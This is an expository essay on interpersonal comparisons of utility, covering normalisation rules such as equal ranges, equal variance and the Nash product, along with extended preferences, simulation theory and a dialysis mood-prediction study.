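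| Option | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Opera (a) | 1 | 0 |
| Comedy (b) | 0.05 | 1 |
| Football match (c) | 0 | 1 |
| Staying at home (d) | 0 | 0 |

Ann cares about the opera and very little else. Bob likes the comedy and the match equally, and would be just as happy staying at home as going to the opera.

### Equal ranges

The simplest rule sets everyone's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, and then adds:

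W(x) = Σᵢ [uᵢ(x) − minᵢ] / [maxᵢ − minᵢ],

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are person i's lowest and highest utilities. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. If someone multiplies Bob's original utilities by 3, the top and bottom of his fraction both triple, so the result stays the same. The utilities in the table already run from 0 to 1. The comedy therefore wins with 1.05, against 1 for the opera and 1 for the match.

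In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. Their main change was to allow a rule to use the strength of people's preferences, which Arrow's independence condition forbids.

An example in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) shows why one might want to remove Arrow's condition. One person's utilities for three options are 1, 0 and α, and another's are 0, 1 and α. The condition requires society to rank the options the same way for every α between 0 and 1, but the third option looks like a poor compromise when α is close to 0 and an excellent one when α is close to 1.

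Dhillon and Mertens replace Arrow's condition with the independence of redundant alternatives. An option is redundant if everyone finds it exactly as good as some remaining option. The social ranking of the remaining options must not depend on people's preferences over the redundant ones. Brandl adapts this condition to people who disagree about probabilities, and his version of the proof helps explain why the range matters. A further axiom makes the weight on Bob's utilities depend only on Bob's preferences. With lotteries available, Bob's possible utilities fill the interval from his worst option to his best. Removing redundant options never shortens that interval, because something as good as his best option and something as bad as his worst always remain. Removing them can change almost everything else, such as how many options lie in the middle. His weight can therefore depend only on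 the interval's length, and anonymity then makes the weights equal.

Karni and Weymark derive the same rule by adding an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's premises, which do not settle how much weight each person's utility gets. The axiom covers cases in which two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. The result therefore depends heavily on when two preferences count as equally strong.

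Awkwardly, the rule can let an option nobody would choose change the friends' decision. Suppose somebody mentions karaoke (e), which is worth 0 to Ann and −1 to Bob. Nobody would choose it, since Ann would be just as happy at home and Bob much happier. But Bob's utilities now run from −1 to 1, so the rule halves all the gaps between them. The opera gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the comedy gets 0.05 + 1 = 1.05, so the friends now go to the opera.

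Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) report in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called equal ranges "extremely unsatisfactory" for this sort of reason. Dhillon and Mertens respond by assuming a list of options broad enough to include everyone's best and worst possibilities from the start, so that mentioning karaoke would change nothing. But the choice of an evening out would then depend on terrible, remote possibilities. Suppose Bob's worst possible fate is a thousand times as far below staying at home as the comedy is above it, while Ann's is only a hundred times as far below as the opera is above. Ann's favourite evening would then count for about ten times as much as Bob's, though his greater fear of that fate seems to have little to do with how much he enjoys comedy.

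Gonczarowski and Segev propose measuring each person's range only over the Pareto frontier, the options and lotteries that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. They prove that six axioms uniquely determine this version. In the example, the frontier consists of the opera, the comedy and the lotteries between them, so karaoke no longer matters. Ann's utilities there run from 0.05 to 1 and Bob's from 0 to 1, so after rescaling both the opera and the comedy total exactly 1. With two people, the ends of the frontier always tie, because each person's best point on it is the other's worst. Excluding karaoke therefore also discards the information that made the comedy win.

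### Equal variance

A second rule equalises how widely each person's utilities spread around their average. With m options, person i's variance is

σᵢ² = (1/m) Σₓ [uᵢ(x) − μᵢ]²,

where μᵢ is the average of i's utilities. The rule divides each person's utilities by σᵢ, the square root of the variance, and adds:

V(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ(x) / σᵢ.

Ann's σ is about 0.426 and Bob's is 0.5. The opera therefore scores 1/0.426, or about 2.35. The comedy scores 0.05/0.426 + 1/0.5, or about 2.12, so this time the opera wins.

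Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* that equal variance is the most plausible way to give everyone "equal say". According to Treutlein's (2023) summary in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, people in their model vote by submitting utility functions. Given strong assumptions of ignorance about what the others will submit, equal variance gives all voters the same chance of changing which option comes out best.

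The evening-out example shows how equal ranges can fail to achieve this. The four options form six pairs. Bob has a full gap of 1 in four of them, while Ann has a gap of 1 or nearly 1 in only three and almost no gap in the rest. On the 0-to-1 scale, Bob therefore has a strong influence on more of the comparisons than Ann does. Variance reflects this difference because it equals half the average squared gap between two options drawn at random. Equalising the variances raises Ann's utilities relative to Bob's by about 17%, enough to change the winner.

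But an average over options depends on how we count them. Suppose two theatres are showing the same opera and both friends are indifferent between the theatres. If we list the opera twice, Ann's σ rises to 0.482 and Bob's falls to 0.490, and the comedy wins by 2.14 to 2.07. The second theatre is redundant in Dhillon and Mertens's sense, and adding it would not change the result under equal ranges. A defender of equal variance can reply that each listing should get half the weight. That is sensible, but the rule then needs a weighting of the options as well as people's preferences, and someone has to justify the weighting.

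The rule also rewards lying. In the original example, Bob could pretend not to care for football by reporting utilities of 0, 1, 0 and 0. His σ would then fall to 0.433, and the comedy's score would rise to about 2.43, beating the opera. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that any normalisation that respects the Pareto principle either makes one person a dictator or both rewards some lies and lets irrelevant alternatives affect the result. He adds that their joint work failed in a certain sense. So neither the karaoke example nor Bob's lie is enough by itself to rank one rule below the others.

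Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also meant their rule for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and has to weigh the theories against one another. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, applied it to artificial agents in simple simulated worlds based on trolley problems. Each theory i has a credence Cᵢ, the designer's degree of belief in it, and a value function Qᵢ(s, a), which estimates how much future value, by that theory's standards, will follow from action a in state s. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

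Σᵢ Cᵢ [Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)] / σᵢ.

Here μᵢ(s) is the average over the available actions, and σᵢ measures the typical spread over the states that the agent encounters. Those states depend on the agent's policy, so the policy helps set the scale on which the theories are weighed. Ecoffet and Lehman found that irrelevant alternatives affect this method more than they affect a rival method that gives each theory a fixed budget of votes. Their rule equalises influence among theories, which have no welfare to compare.

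### The Nash product

A third rule avoids choosing a factor by multiplying instead of adding. It starts from a fallback, d, which is what happens if there is no agreement, and it maximises the product of everyone's gains over the fallback:

N(x) = [u₁(x) − u₁(d)] × [u₂(x) − u₂(d)] × … × [uₙ(x) − uₙ(d)].

If we multiply Bob's utilities by 3, every product of people's utilities triples, so the order of the products stays the same. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, points out that this kind of rescaling can change the order of sums, which is one reason researchers normalise utilities before adding them.

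Let the fallback be staying at home. Among the four options only the comedy gives both friends a gain, and its product is 0.05. Lotteries can do much better. If the friends go to the opera with probability p and to the comedy otherwise, the product is

(0.05 + 0.95p)(1 − p).

This is greatest at p = 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. Ann's expected utility is then 0.5 and Bob's about 0.53, and the product is about 0.26.

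The mathematician John Nash proposed the rule in 1950 for two people bargaining. He assumed that the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier, that rescaling anyone's utilities doesn't affect it, and that two people in symmetrical positions gain equally. His last assumption was that removing options that wouldn't be chosen doesn't change the outcome, as long as the fallback stays the same.

These assumptions lead to the 47% lottery in a few steps. Multiplying Ann's utilities by 2 and Bob's by 1.9 does not, by assumption, change the outcome. The lottery then gives each of them a utility of 1. The opera gives Ann 2 and Bob 0, the comedy gives Ann 0.1 and Bob 1.9, and no available option or lottery gives them a total of more than 2. In a larger problem that allowed every division of a total of 2, Ann and Bob would be in symmetrical positions, so each would have to get 1. Going back to the real problem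 only removes options they would not choose, so the lottery is still the outcome.

The rule trades Ann's welfare against Bob's at a definite rate, even though no step compares the two. Near the chosen lottery, a 1% increase in Ann's gain makes up for a 1% decrease in Bob's. This amounts to multiplying Bob's utilities by 0.95, the factor at which the opera and the comedy tie.

The result depends heavily on the fallback. Mentioning karaoke makes no difference if the friends would still stay at home when they disagree. But if karaoke is the fallback, Bob's gain from the lottery becomes 2 − p and the best value of p rises to about 97%. Bob gets less because he has more to lose from disagreement. This may predict how two people would bargain, but it is a poor reason for a benevolent friend to favour Ann.

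The economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura suggested in 1979 that when a whole society is choosing, the fallback should be one of the worst states imaginable for everybody, such as the death of all members. Nobody then gains a bargaining advantage from threats, but ordinary decisions come to depend on how each person ranks everyday goods against death. A universal list of options has a similar effect under equal ranges.

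Treutlein prefers the Nash product to equal variance, because he is looking for a compromise that self-interested agents would join. He gives an example with two agents and four outcomes:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Each serves its own interests | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first serves its own interests | −3 | −1 |
| Only the second serves its own interests | −1 | 3 |
| Neither serves its own interests | −4 | 2 |

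The two agents' variances are equal, so the rule adds the columns and selects the third outcome, with a total of 2. The first agent gets −1, when it could have had 0 by refusing to take part. Normalizing by range instead gives the same result, since both ranges are 4. The Nash product would never leave anyone below the fallback, which counts strongly in its favour for an agreement that people are free to reject. This matters less to a giver who wants to do the most good, since a large gain to one friend can be worth a small loss to the other.

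### Hausman's argument

On a desire theory of welfare, equal ranges seem to be more than a convenient rule. Hausman's 1995 argument compares how fully people's preferences are satisfied. A person's preferences cannot be satisfied more fully than when she gets her favourite of all possible options, or less fully than when she gets her least favourite. So two people's preferences seem to be equally satisfied when both are at the top of their rankings, or both at the bottom. The top is therefore assigned 1 and the bottom 0, and the lotteries determine the numbers in between. Hausman concluded that equal ranges are the best interpersonal comparison that preferences allow.

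He also found this comparison morally unattractive, which he took as a reason to stop equating welfare with the satisfaction of preferences. Suppose Bob cares intensely about everything, while Ann is nearly apathetic and only slightly prefers her best option to her worst. Under equal ranges, moving Ann from her worst option to her best matters exactly as much as moving Bob from his worst to his best, yet most people would rather help Bob.

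A desire theorist can ask what Ann's apathy consists in, since her choices between lotteries could be exactly like an enthusiast's. If preferences are only rankings of options and lotteries, her apathy must be a matter of feeling, and on this theory feelings matter only if she has preferences about them. If desires also have psychological strength, her apathy is relevant to her welfare, but then getting one's favourite option need not be worth the same to everyone, and the argument for equal ranges fails. So the two halves of Hausman's argument are most persuasive against different versions of the desire theory. This doesn't refute him, because a theorist who keeps to rankings still has to accept that Ann's apathy is irrelevant, which many will find unacceptable.

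The argument for equal ranges also requires each person to have a best and a worst option. If Ann's utilities rise without limit, she has no best option to set at 1. And if the list covers only four ways to spend an evening, getting her favorite, the opera, doesn't mean that her preferences in general are fully satisfied.

One can also keep equal ranges without claiming that they measure welfare. Aziz compares them to an election in which each voter has one vote. They also stop people from getting their way by reporting huge numbers. Without some normalisation, a rule that maximises the sum would give every item to a person who reported the highest utility for each one. On this reading, the rule is much less vulnerable to Hausman's moral complaint, since few people think that apathetic citizens should have smaller votes. But it is then a rule about how to treat Ann and Bob, and it leaves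 open whether Bob would gain more than Ann. The same is true of equal variance, since its defenders argue for it on grounds of equal say.

### A common unit

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look to the outcomes rather than the people for a way to link people's utility scales. Suppose everyone's utility from a basket of bread and wine is the number of loaves plus some personal function of the amount of wine. Adding t loaves to any basket then raises everyone's utility by t. One can describe adding a loaf without mentioning anyone's preferences, so it can serve as an outside measure of everyone's utility.

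Their definition extends this to changes that involve no physical good. Take a family of transformations φₜ, each of which turns outcomes into other outcomes. φ₀ leaves every outcome as it is, and applying φₛ and then φₜ has the same effect as applying φₛ₊ₜ. The family is a common unit if

uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

for every person i, every outcome x and every feasible amount t. Caradonna and Raines call a set of utility functions interpersonally comparable when such a unit exists. Any single utility function that is smooth enough has a unit of this kind, and choosing a unit fixes the function up to a constant.

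If Ann and Bob have exactly the same preferences, the definition puts them on the same scale. If his utilities were a thousand times hers, a change that raised hers by 1 would raise his by 1,000, and no common unit could exist. The definition therefore rules out Jevons's man who is a thousand times more sensitive in every direction, without any evidence about him.

One can test whether given utilities have a common unit by looking at their gradients. A person's gradient at an outcome lists how fast their utility rises as each component of the outcome increases. There is no common unit if, at even one outcome, some weighted combination of the gradients is zero. The weights must add up to 1, but some may be negative. In that case, no small change can raise everyone's utility by the same amount, because it would also raise the weighted combination by that amount, and a combination whose gradient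 is zero does not respond to small changes. Caradonna and Raines prove the converse under a mild regularity condition, so that if no such combination exists at any outcome, there is a common unit.

They apply the test to money-metric utility, which economists often use to evaluate taxes. A household's money-metric utility is the income it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. In their example with three households, the gradients of these utilities at one outcome, weighted by 6, −9 and 4, add up to zero. The weights themselves add up to 1, so the utilities have no common unit, although all three are measured in money at the same prices.

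Taking logarithms of households' money-metric utilities can change which policy looks better. Suppose two reforms raise the same revenue, but each raises the price of a different good. The first reduces households' total money-metric utility by about 1.55 and the second by about 1.31, so the second looks better. With logarithms, the losses are about 0.65 and 0.88, so the first looks better. The logarithms measure welfare in proportional increases in everything a household consumes, so a 10% rise in consumption counts the same for a household with an income of 2 as for one with an income of 1. This is an assumption about how much each household's gains count, though many people would find it reasonable.

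For preferences over lotteries, a shift of probability can serve as a common unit. In the evening example, one such shift takes probability 2t from staying at home and gives t to the opera and t to the match. This raises Ann's and Bob's expected utilities by t each. With this shift as the unit, their scales are the ones in the table and the comedy wins, as under equal ranges. Another shift from staying at home gives t to the opera but only t/3 to the match. On the original scales, this raises Ann's expected utility by t and Bob's by t/3, so we must multiply his utilities by 3 to express both in the new unit. Other proportions between the opera and the match can make this factor any positive number. Equal variance also corresponds to a shift of this kind.

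The Nash product comes from a different sort of unit, which treats equal proportional gains over the fallback as equal for everyone. Suppose the opera, the comedy and the match each have a 10% chance, and the friends otherwise stay at home, which is the fallback. Raising each of the three chances to 20% doubles both friends' expected utilities above the fallback. Multiplying everyone's utility above the fallback by the same number adds the same amount to the logarithm of each, so the logarithms are the comparable utilities. Maximising their sum is the same as maximising the product of the original utilities.

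Caradonna and Raines show that Harsanyi's weighted sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash product all add up utilities that have a common unit, and differ only in which unit they use. If people's preferences are varied enough, every common unit for lotteries is a shift of probability, a scaling away from some point, or a combination of the two. They also prove that d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem for units still holds when the utilities must have a common unit in this sense, so the case for maximising the sum now includes a definition of a common unit.

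How much this narrows the choice depends on the people. It excludes no factor for Ann and Bob, but it does exclude some when there are more people. If a third friend's utilities are the average of Ann's and Bob's, then Bob's factor determines hers. If his is 1, hers is 1, and if his is 3, hers must be 1.5. We still have to choose Bob's factor, and Caradonna and Raines say that choosing among several possible units takes further economic or moral considerations.

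They are equally clear that the theory does not measure what people feel, and they do not claim that comparable utilities reflect "the literal felicities experienced by each individual". A common unit means that a planner can consistently treat everyone's utilities as amounts of one thing. A hedonist would still want to know whether Ann and Bob equally enjoy an extra chance of the opera and the match, since the shift could add t to both their utilities while one of them barely notices it.

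## Imagining oneself in another's place

A giver cannot use any of the rules for rescaling utilities to find out how much Ann and Bob would enjoy the concert. In everyday life, people try to find this out by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which can mean at least three things.

Suppose Ann is cooking dinner for Bob and can make a hot curry, fried fish or soup. She loves curry, but he can't stand it. His favourite is the fish, and he would ask for it if she gave him the choice. But his father, who died last year, used to fry fish for him. Bob hasn't thought of this, but eating fish tonight would make him miserable, whereas he would enjoy the soup.

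If Ann imagines sitting in Bob's chair with her own tastes, she will make the curry. If she imagines having his tastes in food but otherwise being herself, she will make the fish. If she imagines being Bob, with his memories and his grief as well as his tastes, she will make the soup.

The golden rule is to treat others as we would like them to treat us. If Ann applies it directly to the menu, she will choose the curry. If she follows the "platinum rule", which is to treat others as they would want, she will choose the fish. George Bernard Shaw joked that we should not do to others as we would have them do to us, because their tastes may be different. A defender of the golden rule can reply that Ann presumably wants her own hosts to consider her tastes, so she should consider Bob's. On that reading, the two rules agree. A different problem for the platinum rule is that people sometimes want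 things that will make them unhappy. A desire theorist would therefore ask what Bob would want if he knew how the fish would affect him.

Neither rule involves comparing Bob with anyone else. If Ann and Bob both want the last piece of fish, then under the platinum rule their host has a reason to serve it to each of them but no way to choose between them. To judge who would gain more, the host has to imagine being Ann eating the fish and being Bob eating it, and put both on one scale. Several economists have tried to build such a scale from preferences about who to be.

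### The impartial observer

Kenneth Arrow kept interpersonal comparisons out of his theorem, but he also discussed judgements of the form "state x is better for Ann than state y is for Bob", which he called extended sympathy. In such judgements, we rank people's personal characteristics together with their circumstances.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, illustrate the idea with two diners. Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Each can also rank four further possibilities: being Makena, with her preferences, and eating meat; being Makena and eating fish; being Laurence, with his preferences, and eating meat; and being Laurence and eating fish. A ranking of this kind is called an extended preference. Because it puts different people's situations in a single order, it allows comparisons between people,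 which ordinary preferences do not. If it also covers lotteries, it allows comparisons of units of welfare as well as levels.

Harsanyi used extended preferences to describe an impartial moral judgement. An observer chooses between social states while imagining an equal chance of being each of the n people affected, with that person's circumstances and tastes. Let V(x, i) be the observer's utility for being person i in state x. The observer then prefers the state with the highest value of

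W(x) = (1/n) [V(x, 1) + V(x, 2) + … + V(x, n)].

This is the average utility, which ranks states in the same order as total utility when the number of people is fixed. Unlike Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, the argument assumes from the start that V includes comparisons between people.

In the ticket example, Ann gains 1 from the concert and Bob gains 0.6k, where k is the factor for converting his utilities to her scale. The observer has an even chance of being either of them, so giving Ann the ticket adds 0.5 to the observer's expected utility, while giving it to Bob adds 0.3k. Bob should therefore get the ticket if k is above 5/3, the same threshold as when we added their utilities. It doesn't matter which of the two the observer would rather be in general, because the chance of being each person is the same whoever gets the ticket.

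To find k, we ask the observer to choose between two lotteries. One offers an even chance of being Ann with the ticket or Bob without it, and the other an even chance of being Bob with the ticket or Ann without it. We could find the exact value of k by varying the chances. But choosing between these lotteries amounts to deciding who should get the ticket. The equal chances keep the observer from favouring Ann because she is a friend, but they do not determine how much Bob's gain is worth. Two impartial observers could have different values of k and give the ticket to different people. Harsanyi therefore needs a reason to think that all observers would agree.

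### Why Harsanyi expected agreement

People certainly seem to disagree. One person would rather have an adventurous life and a taste for adventure, while another would rather have a quiet life and a taste for quiet. Harsanyi thought this was because we had left something out of the description of the two lives. Since he believed that the same psychological laws shape everybody's tastes, he argued that if we include the causes of people's tastes in what they are ranking, nothing remains that could make their rankings differ. He writes person i's utility as

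Uᵢ(A) = V(A, Rᵢ),

where A stands for the resources available to i, Rᵢ lists the characteristics that explain i's tastes, and V is the same function for everyone.

Arrow similarly proposed that the list of goods should include "not only the wine but the ability to enjoy and discriminate", and thought that everyone would then have the same utility function. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm called this shared ranking a fundamental preference. Arrow used it only to compare levels of welfare, while Harsanyi also used it to compare units.

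Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that V does not represent anybody's preferences. One of his examples concerns a person who cares more about comfort and less about excitement with age. If c is the amount of comfort, e the amount of excitement and t the person's age, this function represents the person's preferences:

U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

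For a life with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U is 3.81 at age 30 and 3.93 at age 60. This doesn't mean that the person would rather be 60, because age shapes their preferences but isn't one of the things being ranked. We can divide U by t/100 without changing how it ranks comfort and excitement at any given age. The same life then gets 12.70 at age 30 and 6.55 at age 60, so utility now falls with age. Both functions correctly describe how the person's preferences change with age, and neither contains any information about whether the person likes getting older.

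People's education, upbringing and values shape their preferences, but people can also have preferences about which education, upbringing and values to have. Kolm seems to have thought that once we include a cause among the things we rank, it stops influencing the ranking. Broome calls this "a fantasy". He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with an adviser's values, because an academic has some chance of contributing to knowledge. He expects the adviser to have the opposite preference. Adding the causes of each person's values to the descriptions of the two lives doesn't bring their preferences any closer, because Broome still judges both lives by his own values and the adviser judges them by hers.

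Broome's objection seems decisive against the claim that we can derive a shared preference from shared psychological laws. It also shows that Harsanyi's V has the same problem as Ann's and Bob's utilities. Just as we could divide U by a different number for each age, we can multiply V by a different number for each kind of person without changing anyone's preferences or what causes them.

Greaves and Lederman point out, however, that in some passages Harsanyi seems to have thought of V as measuring felt satisfaction. People who knew all the psychological laws would then agree about V as they would about any other fact, whatever their own values were. This is a better argument, but it is no longer based on preferences. It also requires laws about how strongly different kinds of people feel, and List argued that observation can't establish these without an assumption about how feelings turn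 into behaviour.

Broome finds a different argument for agreement mixed in with the first. If Ann took on all of Bob's characteristics, nothing of her own personality would be left, so his life would be exactly as good for her as it is for him. The same is true for anyone else who imagines being Bob. Broome accepts this but denies that everyone must therefore have the same preference about being Bob, because how good Bob's life is for Bob can't depend on what Ann prefers. One could reply that rational and well-informed people will prefer whatever is better, and so agree. But Broome doubts that either he or the financial adviser is irrational, ill-informed or mistaken. He thinks that lives contain several kinds of good, with no exact scale for trading them off, so there may be no fact about which of these two lives is better.

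Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, is still sure that we can compare people's welfare. He takes the failure of these arguments to refute the view that all information about welfare comes from preferences.

### Preferring to be someone else

Greaves and Lederman think that Makena can have a preference about being Laurence, even though she knows she can't literally be Laurence. They compare this preference to a belief in a well-known example by the philosopher John Perry. A shopper notices that someone in the supermarket is spilling sugar but doesn't realise that he is the one doing it. When he finds out, he learns something about his own place in the world, which he could not have learned from a description of the shop that left out which shopper he was. Preferences can also be about one's place in the world. Greaves and Lederman represent the objects of preferences as pairs (w, i),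 where w is a complete description of a world and i is the person whose place one occupies in it. Makena can rank such pairs while knowing who she is, just as a sick person can prefer to be healthy.

Their objection is that extended preferences, though real, cannot give a desire theorist the comparisons that Harsanyi wanted. On a desire theory, an option is better for Bob if he prefers it for himself. If extended preferences are to determine how people compare, it also seems that one position must be better than another if everyone would rather be in it. But these two principles can conflict. Suppose Ann and Bob each prefer going to a party to staying at home. At the same time, each of them would rather be the other at home than be themselves at the party, and would rather be themselves at home than be the other at the party. If everyone else shares these last two kinds of preference, it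 follows that:

- Ann at the party is better off than Ann at home, because that is what she prefers.
- Ann at home is better off than Bob at the party, because everyone would rather be her.
- Bob at the party is better off than Bob at home, because that is what he prefers.
- Bob at home is better off than Ann at the party, because everyone would rather be him.

This implies that Ann at the party is better off than Ann at the party, which is a contradiction. The circle arises because each friend, when imagining being the other, prefers the evening that the other likes less. Ann would rather be Bob at home than Bob at the party, though Bob prefers the party.

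Harsanyi excluded such cases with his principle of acceptance, which requires everyone's extended preferences to agree with Bob's about Bob's own life. He compared this to consumer sovereignty, the idea that people's own preferences define their interests. But Ann can respect Bob's right to go to the party and still think that, if she were him, she would rather be at home. In a similar case from Greaves and Lederman, an academic has so little regard for what bankers want that she would rather be an academic with a banker's preferences than a banker with a banker's preferences. Her preference doesn't seem irrational or uninformed. If we allow preferences like hers, the theory will sometimes conflict with people's own preferences about their lives.

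We could instead require that a rational and fully informed person never prefer a worse position to a better one. This secures the principle of acceptance, but then we can't compare two positions if any two informed people have opposite preferences about them. If even one rational citizen considers education a burden, an educated person isn't better off than an uneducated person who is otherwise in the same position. The same goes for health, pleasure and achievement.

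A stricter requirement would be that an informed person's preferences exactly match the facts about who is better off. All informed people would then have to agree, but the theory would be circular, because it would explain those facts by informed preferences and informed preferences by those facts. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then counting people as rational only if they believe mathematical truths. The requirement would also have odd consequences. For example, Robert's ideal preferences could depend on whether Sarah exists, even if he doesn't care about her, because he would have to agree with her.

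A desire theorist could avoid the circle by denying that other people's preferences about being Bob have anything to do with his welfare. That is plausible, but then extended preferences no longer help to compare him with Ann. Greaves and Lederman suggest that desire theorists instead use either the structure of each person's ranking, as the equal-ranges method does, or the strength of desires as a basic psychological fact. They point out that we already talk as if there were such facts, for example when we say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does.

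### Sympathy instead of empathy

Adler (2014), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*, tries to keep extended preferences but change what the observer imagines. One reason is that people have characteristics an observer could not acquire. Someone born in 1980 could not have been born in the first century BC without being a different person. Another reason is that an observer might rank positions on grounds unrelated to welfare. In Adler's example, five people have incomes from $20,000 to $100,000. An observer who is completely impartial between herself and others might not care which of the five she is, because the distribution is the same in every case. But the person with $100,000 is better off than the person with $20,000, other things equal.

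Adler's observer considers each person with unreserved sympathy and asks what she would want for that person's sake, without imagining that she becomes them. This deals with both problems, because she can care in this way about someone from another century, and because she is now thinking about how well each life goes.

But people can care about someone without wanting what that person wants. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, cites the parent who tells a child to eat spinach because it is good for the child, whether or not the child likes it. Adler's observer can also consider Bob's preferences without treating them as decisive, so she might serve him the soup even though he would ask for the fish. Even if we required her to defer to Bob about which dish is better for him, she could still disagree with other sympathetic observers about whether Bob eating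 his fish is better off than Ann eating her curry. We could count only the comparisons on which all such observers agree, which would give a partial ranking like Sen's. How complete it was would depend on how much the observers' values differed.

Greaves and Lederman object that Adler's observer is forming a belief about who is better off. If so, her attitude can't be what makes one person better off than the other, and someone who wanted to derive comparisons from preferences has given up on that project. This seems right, but it matters only to a desire theorist. A hedonist can accept that the observer is forming a belief about how people feel, though we would then need to know what evidence she has for it. Gandjour also objects that Adler's method ranks people by how well off they are but doesn't measure how much better off one is than another. A utilitarian would need those amounts.

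### A standard that comes from bargaining

In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (2009), the game theorist Ken Binmore agrees with Harsanyi that rational ethics would have little content if utilities were not comparable, but he explains differently how people could come to share a standard of comparison. His book *Natural Justice* treats the standard as a product of social evolution. In his account, people settle everyday conflicts by asking what they would agree to if they didn't know which position they would occupy. This requires a rate for trading Ann's utility against Bob's. People learn such rates from those around them, and a rate tends to survive if nobody could get a better deal by using another. People who grow up in the same society therefore come to use similar rates.

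In Binmore's theory, these rates adjust until the fair agreement is the one people would reach by bargaining, which is the outcome with the highest Nash product. In the earlier example of an evening out, the Nash product gave Bob a factor of 0.95, which makes the two friends' gains equal. If they faced this choice repeatedly, 0.95 would become their standard. If Ann's utility for the comedy then rose from 0.05 to 0.5, the comedy would have the highest Nash product, and Bob's factor would fall to 0.5. Bob would not have changed, and Ann would enjoy the opera as much as before, but Bob's gains would count for about half as much.

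This could explain why people in one society usually agree about comparisons, and why Robbins found that these comparisons differ from place to place. But agreement reached this way is not evidence of how much anyone enjoys anything. If one caste had much more bargaining power than another, both might come to accept a standard that favoured the stronger caste. Binmore's account is about how people settle conflicts, so it doesn't require measuring feelings, but a hedonist will want other evidence.

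### Simulating another mind

Most people who imagine being someone else want to know how that person feels, not whether they would like to be that person. The philosopher Alvin Goldman developed this idea in *Simulation and interpersonal utility* (1995). According to *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered* (2014), he claimed that ordinary people compare others' utilities by simulation and that simulation is a reliable way to do so.

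Gandjour contrasts two accounts of how Ann might work out what Bob feels. On theory-theory, she infers it from general beliefs about what causes which feelings, much as she might predict the weather. On simulation theory, she uses her own mind as a model of his. She pretends to have his beliefs and desires, sees how she responds, and attributes that response to him. She can compare Bob with another friend by simulating each of them and noting which response is stronger. The two responses are on the same scale because both occur in her mind.

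But she is using her own scale, so the comparison is correct only if Bob's mind turns the same beliefs, desires and circumstances into the same feelings that hers does. If he felt everything ten times as strongly as she does, her simulation of him would be exactly the same. Simulation therefore relies on an assumption like the one List needed to compare two people's heartbeats.

The philosopher Mauro Rossi defended an assumption of this kind in 2011. According to Gandjour, Rossi argued that we can't interpret other people's behaviour without believing that they would form the same preferences as we would in the same circumstances. But interpreting behaviour seems to require less than this, because Ann could explain Bob's choice of the fish equally well if all his feelings were ten times as strong as hers. The similarity of human bodies, which supported the nurse's judgement in the morphine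 case, is a better reason to trust simulation, at least for rough comparisons.

Simulation can also fail between similar minds if the person imagining gets the circumstances wrong. When Ann imagines Bob eating fish, she may leave out his father. Researchers can test for such mistakes by comparing the predictions of people who imagine a situation with reports from people who are in it.

### Predicting life on dialysis

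Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, ran such a test with 49 haemodialysis patients and 49 people without major health problems. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. Haemodialysis uses a machine to filter the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Most patients spend about three hours on the machine three times a week and have to follow a strict diet.

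Everyone carried a small computer for a week. It beeped at a random moment in every 90 minutes or two hours of the day and asked how they had been feeling just before the beep, on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Patients answered 39 times on average and healthy participants 43 times. At the end of the week, both groups read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated how much time they would spend in each mood if they were that patient. The researchers asked most of the healthy participants to imagine having been on dialysis for at least a year. The patients also estimated their mood if they had never had kidney disease. These were the averages:

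| | Patients | Healthy participants |
|---|---|---|
| Mood measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own estimate for a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Estimate for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimate for life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The difference in measured mood between the groups was small and not statistically significant. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. But healthy people predicted that on dialysis they would feel bad on average, more than a full point below the patients' measured mood, which was fairly good. Only about a third of the eligible patients agreed to take part, but the sample doesn't seem to have left out the most miserable ones, since patients who declined rated their typical mood at 0.74 on a short questionnaire, about the same as those who took part.

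The patients made the opposite mistake. They thought that without kidney disease their mood would have averaged 1.16, well above the 0.83 that the researchers measured in healthy people. This is especially a problem for simulation because each patient was imagining a different life for their own mind, so even having the same mind doesn't guarantee accuracy. Riis and colleagues suggest that patients may have imagined the joy of recovering instead of ordinary life in good health.

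The gap between prediction and report has two main explanations. Patients may have adapted, so that their moods really are close to those of healthy people. Or they may have changed how they use the scale, so that they now call a feeling "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call it "slightly pleasant". In that case, the healthy participants' predictions could be more accurate than they look.

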